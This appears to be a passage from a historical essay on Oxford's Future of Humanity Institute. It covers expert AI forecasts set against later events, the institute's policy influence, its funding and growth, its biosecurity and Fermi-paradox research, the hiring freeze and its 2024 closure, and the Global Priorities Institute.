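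The survey also asked about narrower tasks, and several of these can now be compared with events:

| Task | Median estimate in the 2016 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | about 2024 | Language models could do this by 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a good grade | about 2026 | Language models could do this by early 2023 |
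| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | about 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90 |

The researchers' forecasts were a few years too late for code and essays but about 25 years too late for the Putnam. They may have assumed that tasks few people can do would also be the last that machines learned. Experts have continued to make such mistakes. In 2026, for example, GovAI reported that language models already had abilities relevant to biological weapons that experts had not expected until after 2030.

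Grace and a partly different team repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Their combined estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. As in the first survey, the question about jobs oddly produced a much later date, 2116.

### Preparing for AI that arrives early

If experts disagree this much, it makes sense to prepare for AI that arrives well before the average estimate. FHI had promised more research on this. In the first half of 2017, Bostrom began a project on what people working on AI safety could do if human-level AI were close, Owen Cotton-Barratt led a workshop on measures people could take quickly if AI improved much faster than expected, and Ord ran a forecasting exercise on when advanced AI would arrive.

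FHI carried out this plan but seems to have published little or nothing from it. Its updates for the rest of 2017 list no paper or report from any of the three, and Sandberg doesn't mention them in his account of its AI research. FHI may have shared some of its thinking privately, since Bostrom was then advising what it called "key actors" in AI policy. The closest public product is probably Dafoe's scenario of a laboratory with 6 to 24 months to go. Outsiders can't tell whether FHI's ideas for a fast arrival of AI were good, and researchers who now face that situation can't easily build on them.

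### Evidence to governments

FHI's clearest claim of influence on policy concerned the British Parliament. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in spring 2016 on the need for robust and transparent AI systems. That October the committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science. The commission would study the social, ethical and legal effects of AI and advise on regulation. FHI reported that the committee cited a written submission from the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism, in its recommendation. FHI also reported that the government had announced in January 2017 that it intended to create the commission.

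The government did not set up a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In November 2017 it instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised on the use of data in general as well as AI. The Centre's first reviews covered online targeting and bias in algorithms rather than the extreme risks that concerned FHI. The government also set up an Office for Artificial Intelligence within the civil service. These bodies took on part of what the committee wanted, but FHI had reported the commission as a result when no commission existed. It also isn't clear how much difference FHI's evidence made, since the committee heard from many others.

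FHI staff continued to advise politicians. Niel Bowerman had spoken to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee about AI ethics in 2016, and FHI had answered a White House request for information. In September 2017 Brundage spoke to a group of British MPs interested in AI, and he and Dafoe wrote FHI's submission to a House of Lords inquiry on the subject. Dafoe addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence in October 2018. Oxford later based an impact case for the REF, the national assessment of British university research, on several of FHI's AI papers, including Bostrom's on openness.

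FHI's staff and students may have had more effect on government than its submissions did. In November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institute was much closer to FHI's concerns than the data ethics centre had been. By November 2025 Jade Leung, who had joined FHI's strategy team as a doctoral student in 2017, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

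## Did FHI become the larger and more focused institute it planned?

At the start of 2017 FHI received and spent about £1m a year. It held about £327,000 in reserves that it could use for any purpose, enough to cover four months' spending. These figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), which explained its grant of £1,620,452 to FHI that March. FHI's other funders included the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust, several private donors and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Most of the money came as academic grants, whose size and timing were hard to predict.

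FHI planned to put £1m of the new grant into its reserves and spend the rest on junior staff. With about a year's spending in reserve, it could offer someone a job before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded, or keep a researcher on between grants. FHI calculated that it could now hire three more people and still have enough money to last until early 2020.

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He also valued the philosophical skill of FHI's researchers and the institute's work with DeepMind. Beckstead was close to the people he was judging, since he had written a report on technological risks with Bostrom, Ord and other FHI researchers in 2014. But the assessment lists four weaknesses, none of which FHI had mentioned in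 its review.

### The funder's reservations

Open Philanthropy thought that FHI's junior researchers might choose better projects, or carry them out better, with more guidance from senior ones. In 2018 FHI launched the Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which young researchers spent two years learning and working at the institute. FHI created it because job applicants often seemed too narrow and uninterested in linking their research with other people's, but it may also have given some junior researchers more guidance. Bostrom remained a distant manager. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter that draws mainly on interviews with former staff, reports that Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, knocked on his office door only seven or eight times in five years. When Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he praised Bostrom's intellectual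 leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff.

The assessment also warned that extra money might achieve little, because Bostrom had done much of FHI's most important work himself and already had funding. This was too pessimistic about the research, because other people led the AI governance program, the biosecurity team and the work on Ord's book. But FHI did depend on Bostrom to deal with the university. Oxford investigated him in 2023, and Ough was told that during the investigation it refused to discuss the institute's future with FHI's staff because that was a matter for the director.

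FHI later gained the policy experience it had lacked. Sandberg names eight researchers whom the British Parliament invited to speak, and in 2021 FHI co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on making Britain more resilient to extreme risks.

Open Philanthropy's last concern was that FHI had limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology. FHI's skill in machine learning improved. For example, Owain Evans and two research scholars helped create a test of whether language models give true answers, which Ough says major developers still use. Improvement in biotechnology is harder to claim, because much of FHI's later biosecurity work dealt with policy and statistics rather than laboratory science.

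### Growth until 2020

By summer 2017 FHI had secured 50% more office space, although it would share this with the proposed Institute for Effective Altruism. It had also hired a web officer, Laura Pomarius, a small step towards the stronger communications it had promised. It reported plans to divide its research management into more independent units and streamline its operations team.

That team was losing people. Kathryn Mecrow, whom FHI had hired as administrative officer in 2016, left in the summer for the Centre for Effective Altruism. In its next update, FHI announced the departures of Kyle Scott and Niel Bowerman, who had both been central to its operations for several years. FHI had said in its review that a greater focus on operations had made it run more smoothly, so these departures came at a bad time.

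The next grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended in July 2018, was far larger, with awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years. The maximum works out at almost £4.5m a year, more than three times what FHI had expected to spend in 2017. The largest parts were for Cotton-Barratt's training programme, biosecurity and GovAI. Sandberg, who puts the grant at £13.3m, writes that the donation behind it was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

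FHI's staff peaked at around 40 shortly before the pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors. The review's total of 24 included research associates, so the payroll probably grew by more than the two-thirds these numbers suggest. Sandberg recalls desks in every conceivable space and research meetings with standing room only.

FHI became larger, but it does not seem to have become more focused. Sandberg writes that it expanded in several directions and that staff could create their own subgroups with wide autonomy. It funded doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Later it added a program on whether AI systems could be sentient, and another on the physical limits of what any civilisation could achieve. Many of FHI's best ideas had come from this kind of breadth, so more focus might not have been an improvement. But Sandberg admits that FHI "somewhat failed" to replace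 its informal way of working with a structure that suited its size.

### Biosecurity and macrostrategy

When FHI published its review, Piers Millett was outlining a paper on the cost-effectiveness of dealing with different biological risks. He and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published it within the year as *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. According to Kumar (2017) in *FLI September, 2017 Newsletter*, they roughly estimated the risk that biotechnology could cause human extinction and compared the cost-effectiveness of reducing that risk with that of existing biosecurity work. They found that preventing extinction could be the better investment even on conservative estimates.

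This is mainly because extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, so a tiny reduction in its probability can count for more than a large reduction in ordinary outbreaks. People who give less weight to future generations, or who distrust estimates of such small probabilities, could reasonably disagree.

FHI published two related papers at about the same time. One was a journal version of the institute's 2016 proposal that laboratories buy liability insurance for dangerous experiments. In the other, Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued that a global biological catastrophe is more likely to come from human technology than from a natural pandemic.

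Snyder-Beattie was then setting up a bigger biosecurity team. In early 2020 the team noticed the coronavirus outbreak and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers also set up a forecasting project that advised several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Brauner and colleagues estimated how well different government measures reduced the spread of the virus. Sandberg considers their study among FHI's most influential work on the pandemic. Two other researchers compiled a dataset of dangerous pathogens that had escaped from laboratories.

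In macrostrategy, Ord, Sandberg and Drexler released their paper on the Fermi paradox in 2018. They argued that the puzzle largely disappears once people take proper account of how little they know. If the chance of life starting on a suitable planet is equally likely to be one in a hundred or one in a trillion trillion, the average is about one in two hundred. That average would mean a galaxy full of life, yet there is still a 50% chance that the galaxy is almost empty. Finding no sign of aliens is then less surprising, and weaker evidence that civilisations tend to destroy themselves.

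Ord took three years to write the book on existential risk that he had "started preparing to write" in 2016. *The Precipice* came out in March 2020. Ord argued that humanity's power was growing faster than its wisdom, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. The book had more political influence than most of FHI's research. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted it at the UN General Assembly in 2021, and Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations.

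### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. FHI had always relied on short contracts, and it could no longer easily replace people who left. GovAI left in 2021. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen to their 2017 level, according to Ough. FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year.

Lack of money was not the cause. Open Philanthropy recommended $939,263 for doctoral posts in February 2020, about $1.6m for the Research Scholars Programme that May, and another $3.1m for research scholars in 2021. It also recommended $400,000 for FHI's administration, payable through an outside charity. The 2021 grant suggests that the hiring freeze may not have been absolute, and Ough reports that the university sometimes relaxed it after negotiation.

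A large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent, which Sandberg blames on the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and then on the freezes. Some of the award may never have reached FHI. By January 2021, when Open Philanthropy last updated its figures, it had committed $12.25m, roughly 70% of the maximum. The rest depended on successful hiring.

Oxford has not publicly explained the freeze. Former staff told Ough that they thought its purpose was to throttle their work. They had long complained about the university's bureaucracy, and one administrator counted the 308 emails it took to get a single small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led the pandemic forecasting project, was offered philanthropic money to expand it worldwide, but the expansion never happened, partly because the university would have found it too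 difficult to accept a grant that paid for outside software engineers.

But FHI was also difficult to work with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine version of Ough's account, adds that the faculty once had to keep paying for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. More seriously, the two sides valued different things. Bowerman told Ough that the faculty wanted widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world".

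Attempts to repair the relationship made it worse. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, which was badly received. Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter reached the faculty without his involvement, and Bostrom thought this set FHI back about a year. Senior staff considered hiring a chief executive, joining a college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving Oxford, but none of these plans succeeded.

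In a brainstorming exercise in 2019, many FHI staff named administrative obstacles, including a hiring freeze, as a threat to the institute's existence. Someone also worried that too much research stayed in private documents, as the work on AI arriving early probably did.

In January 2023 Bostrom publicly apologized for an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. In it he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He now called the email disgusting and repudiated it. The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* reported that some academics found the apology evasive. On whether he supported eugenics, for example, Bostrom had answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood". Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it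 did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

A few months later, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, an article in Oxford's student newspaper, covered the email as background but did not report that it had caused the closure. A university spokesperson told the newspaper that the decision had been difficult and thanked the researchers, but did not give a reason. Oxford gave Ough an equally general statement, saying that it regularly considers how best to organise its research.

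Only Bostrom has given a specific explanation. He told Ough that Oxford had said it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him.

The dates partly support this account, because the email cannot have caused a freeze that began more than two years before it became public. The email may still have made the university less willing to save FHI, and the suspension left the institute without its director for months, but there is no public evidence that it led to the closure. Lack of capacity doesn't fully explain the closure either, since within four months Oxford announced a new laboratory in the same faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI, although a new laboratory might be easier to manage than FHI had become.

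Most of the public evidence comes from FHI's side, and the magazine that published Ough's article receives money from Open Philanthropy. The admissions in Sandberg's history are therefore more credible than its complaints. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford. He advises anyone founding a similar institute to protect researchers from bureaucracy without ignoring the institution that employs them. He also concludes that long-term money with few restrictions on topics is more valuable than a very large grant.

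### The Global Priorities Institute

The Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism opened as the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). FHI was still using the old name in the summer of 2017. GPI officially became part of the university in January 2018, according to *Updates from the Global Priorities Institute and how to get involved* (2018). *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, announced the opening that April.

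The Global Priorities Institute was almost certainly the same project. The University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens* shows that Hilary Greaves was the director and William MacAskill had one of the core posts. Luke Ding, who had offered to pay both salaries in 2016, committed over £1m. Open Philanthropy gave over £2m, and the investor Shamil Chandaria committed another £1m.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied effective altruism formally, in philosophy and economics, as FHI had said the new institute would. Its researchers worked on how much weight to give future generations, how to act when moral theories disagree, and how AI might affect economic growth. GPI reports holding 20 academic workshops, and it ran a training programme whose graduates went on to universities including Stanford and MIT.

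GPI belonged to the same faculty as FHI, studied some of the same questions and shared a major funder, but its work looked more like ordinary academic research. Ough pointed out that GPI had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, which suggested that FHI's troubles had more to do with how it operated than with what it studied. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, so it no longer shows that a more conventional institute could last at Oxford. But its closing notice gives no reason, so the closure doesn't show that the faculty was hostile to this kind of research either.
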